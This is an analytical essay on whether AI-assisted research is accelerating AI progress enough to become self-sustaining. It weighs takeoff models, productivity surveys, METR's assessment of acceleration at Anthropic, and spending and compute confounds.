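People who forecast a takeoff usually assume that very many AI researchers will work at once. Alan Chan and colleagues, for instance, assume in a 2026 paper that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. In a follow-up essay, Naam argues that experiments with teams of agents show much smaller returns. More agents can finish more separate jobs, but in the clearest evidence from larger teams, their ability to solve harder problems grows no faster than the logarithm of their number. In the growth model, returns that weak rule out hyperbolic growth whatever the value of r.

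This is a serious objection to the idea of a billion agents making one breakthrough after another. Its weakest part is the extrapolation from much smaller experiments to a billion agents, and Naam himself says the data are thin. Progress also doesn't always depend on solving one hard problem. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contributors try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements made the training 33 times as fast, an average gain of about 4% each. Many agents could look for improvements of that size at the same time.

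So far, AI agents have made only small contributions to the speedrun. METR gave six models a budget of up to $10,000 to improve on a record from March 2026. It estimated that people work about 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed, mostly on ideas that fail. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the low ones. On this view, each new agent produces a burst of easy improvements, and progress then slows until a better agent arrives.

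The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects a more sudden change, by analogy with mathematics. In a passage quoted by Noahpinion, he observes that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, but one had recently solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. (OpenAI had announced that about 10,000 of its agents, working together, had resolved a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.) Patel thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that models excel at, because there are many easy discoveries for a system that doesn't tire and can connect ideas from different fields, and the system can check its answers. He estimates that an automated researcher working ten times as fast as a person, day and night, would do about 50 times as much work in a week.

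The weakest assumption here is that AI research is as easy to check as mathematics. A computer can check a formal proof with little computation, but finding out whether a training method works at large scale takes a large training run, so fifty times as much research work would not mean fifty times as many experiments. Small tests also tend to favour methods with better constants over methods with better exponents, so the discoveries that would do most to refute step 4 are among the hardest to check.

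Less than a year earlier, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) was more doubtful. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he called it "super implausible" that automated researchers without a child's basic ability to learn would discover how to build general intelligence. Progress in mathematics since then is evidence that models can make important discoveries without learning as children do. It's weaker evidence that they can discover a new way to learn, which is harder to define and check than a theorem.

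### How much faster do researchers work?

The most uncertain part of the feedback loop is how much research speeds up as models improve. Most of the large estimates come from asking people how productive they feel.

| Evidence | Apparent effect | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Trial with programmers, early 2025 | Tasks took 19% longer with AI | Measured |
| Later trial, some of the same programmers | Tasks took 18% less time | Measured |
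| Later trial, new programmers | Tasks took 4% less time | Measured |
| Survey of technical workers, 2026 | 1.4 to 2 times as productive | Self-reported |
| Anthropic staff using Claude Mythos Preview | About 4 times as productive | Self-reported |
| Anthropic staff using its best unreleased model | About 12 times as productive | Self-reported |

The measured figures come from METR (2026). The later trial's results are so uncertain that they are consistent with no effect. METR thinks AI probably sped up the programmers by late 2025, and that the trial may understate the gain because the people and tasks that benefited most may have been missing from it. But METR also found in its earlier trial that programmers' own estimates can be quite unreliable.

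The twelvefold figure comes from interviews and informal Slack polls, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* It's double what the staff reported a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5. In Cunningham and colleagues' formula, a twelvefold gain over 16 points would be just enough to make the loop self-sustaining. But the newer model probably scores more than 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which would lower the gain per point.

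There are good reasons to discount figures like these. In a May review, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, question design and framing, and concluded that it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, a fourfold gain would require AI assistance to be as useful as having every technical employee do everything four times as fast, including thinking and attending meetings. The post describes this as very unlikely.

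Counting lines of code doesn't rely on people's opinions, but it has other problems. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that the lines of code each engineer adds per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. A July 2026 note from METR converts this into a gain in research. If a researcher used to spend half the time coding, and coding output rises eightfold, one standard formula gives an overall gain of 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times. The gain falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 times if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. These estimates assume that a new line of code is as useful as an old one, but AI systems may just write longer programs.

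Anthropic also reported in a September 2026 post that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, although people still supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Naam notes that in Anthropic's data AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of tasks but completes none autonomously. The data fits a rapid increase in AI assistance, but it doesn't show how much sooner that assistance will bring the next model.

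### What METR found inside Anthropic

The strongest evidence for an acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal benchmark results, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team relied partly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which allowed the team to include models that Anthropic had not released.

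Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes two estimates of how much progress has sped up. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's researchers judge that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

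Unreleased models help explain why the public index still looks like a straight line. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October 2026, and Epoch AI can't include models that the public can't use. If laboratories keep their best models private for longer, the index will fall further behind the best models that exist.

However, Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the researchers analysed the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. Part of the acceleration may therefore come from Anthropic gaining on its rivals rather than from the whole field speeding up.

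If only algorithms sped up, their rate of improvement would also have to more than triple to double the overall pace. Suppose again that effective compute normally grows twelvefold a year, fourfold from physical compute and threefold from algorithms. Doubling that pace on a logarithmic scale means 144-fold growth. If physical compute still grows fourfold, algorithms must become 36 times as efficient each year, which is more than they would normally gain in three years. Training on more tasks that resemble the benchmarks could raise scores just as much with less improvement in general ability, and METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks.

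METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and that other causes played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff told the researchers that AI mainly helps people do research and makes few contributions entirely on its own. The 80% figure is the least well supported part of the report, because it's a judgement based on interviews and internal records, without a comparison to a lab that lacked AI assistance.

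Outsiders can't check that judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI speeds up the research. He also promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

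METR's findings are compatible with a loop that is still too weak to sustain itself. In the example with 144-fold growth, if AI accounts for 80% of the extra progress, then AI has made algorithms improve about 2.8 times as fast. If research productivity rose by the same factor over 16 index points, it gained about 6% per point, and the loop's strength is 0.42. AI could have caused a large acceleration that would fade if the numbers of people and chips stopped growing.

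But METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, data or compute that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. Its researchers aren't confident about this, because their view changed several times as they received more information. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

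### How much of the speed-up did money buy?

Developers can speed up progress for a while by spending more, even if AI systems contribute nothing to research. Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Mythos's large improvement might reflect an unusual increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't repeat. METR's access to internal records makes such an increase a less likely explanation for the acceleration at Anthropic as a whole, but developers can also spend more on things other than training compute.

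Developers can also increase the compute for one kind of training much faster than their total compute. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's revised estimates, predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute. If that share rises from 1% to 50%, the compute for reinforcement learning grows 50-fold on top of any growth in the total, but the share can't rise 50-fold again. This kind of acceleration would be temporary and would not come from feedback.

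The median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August, according to an OpenAI chart described by Willison (2026). Over 250 working days, that comes to $150,000 a year. Another hundredfold increase would bring it to $15 million a year for each researcher. Spending can continue to rise, but it can't keep growing as fast as it did in 2026 unless the agents become valuable enough to justify budgets of that size.

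Some of the acceleration may therefore come from a rapid switch to AI assistance. AI would still be the cause, but much of the gain would come only once. Feedback could sustain itself only if better agents sped up research without similar growth in spending on them.

Money can also form a feedback loop. Better AI models earn more revenue or attract more investment, which developers spend on chips and data for the next models. Cunningham and colleagues add this loop to their model and find that it could contribute to acceleration even if AI systems did little of the research. They expect large economic loops to work more slowly than the software loop. Such a loop could also run into limits on power and capital. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

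To separate these causes, researchers need to know how much each laboratory spends on staff, experiments and AI agents over time. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on the cost of running agents for research. They suggest that laboratories randomly assign teams different amounts of labour and computing power. A cheaper option is to survey managers about how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If progress at Anthropic kept accelerating after its spending on agents levelled off, that would be much better evidence of self-sustaining feedback than a single year of faster growth.
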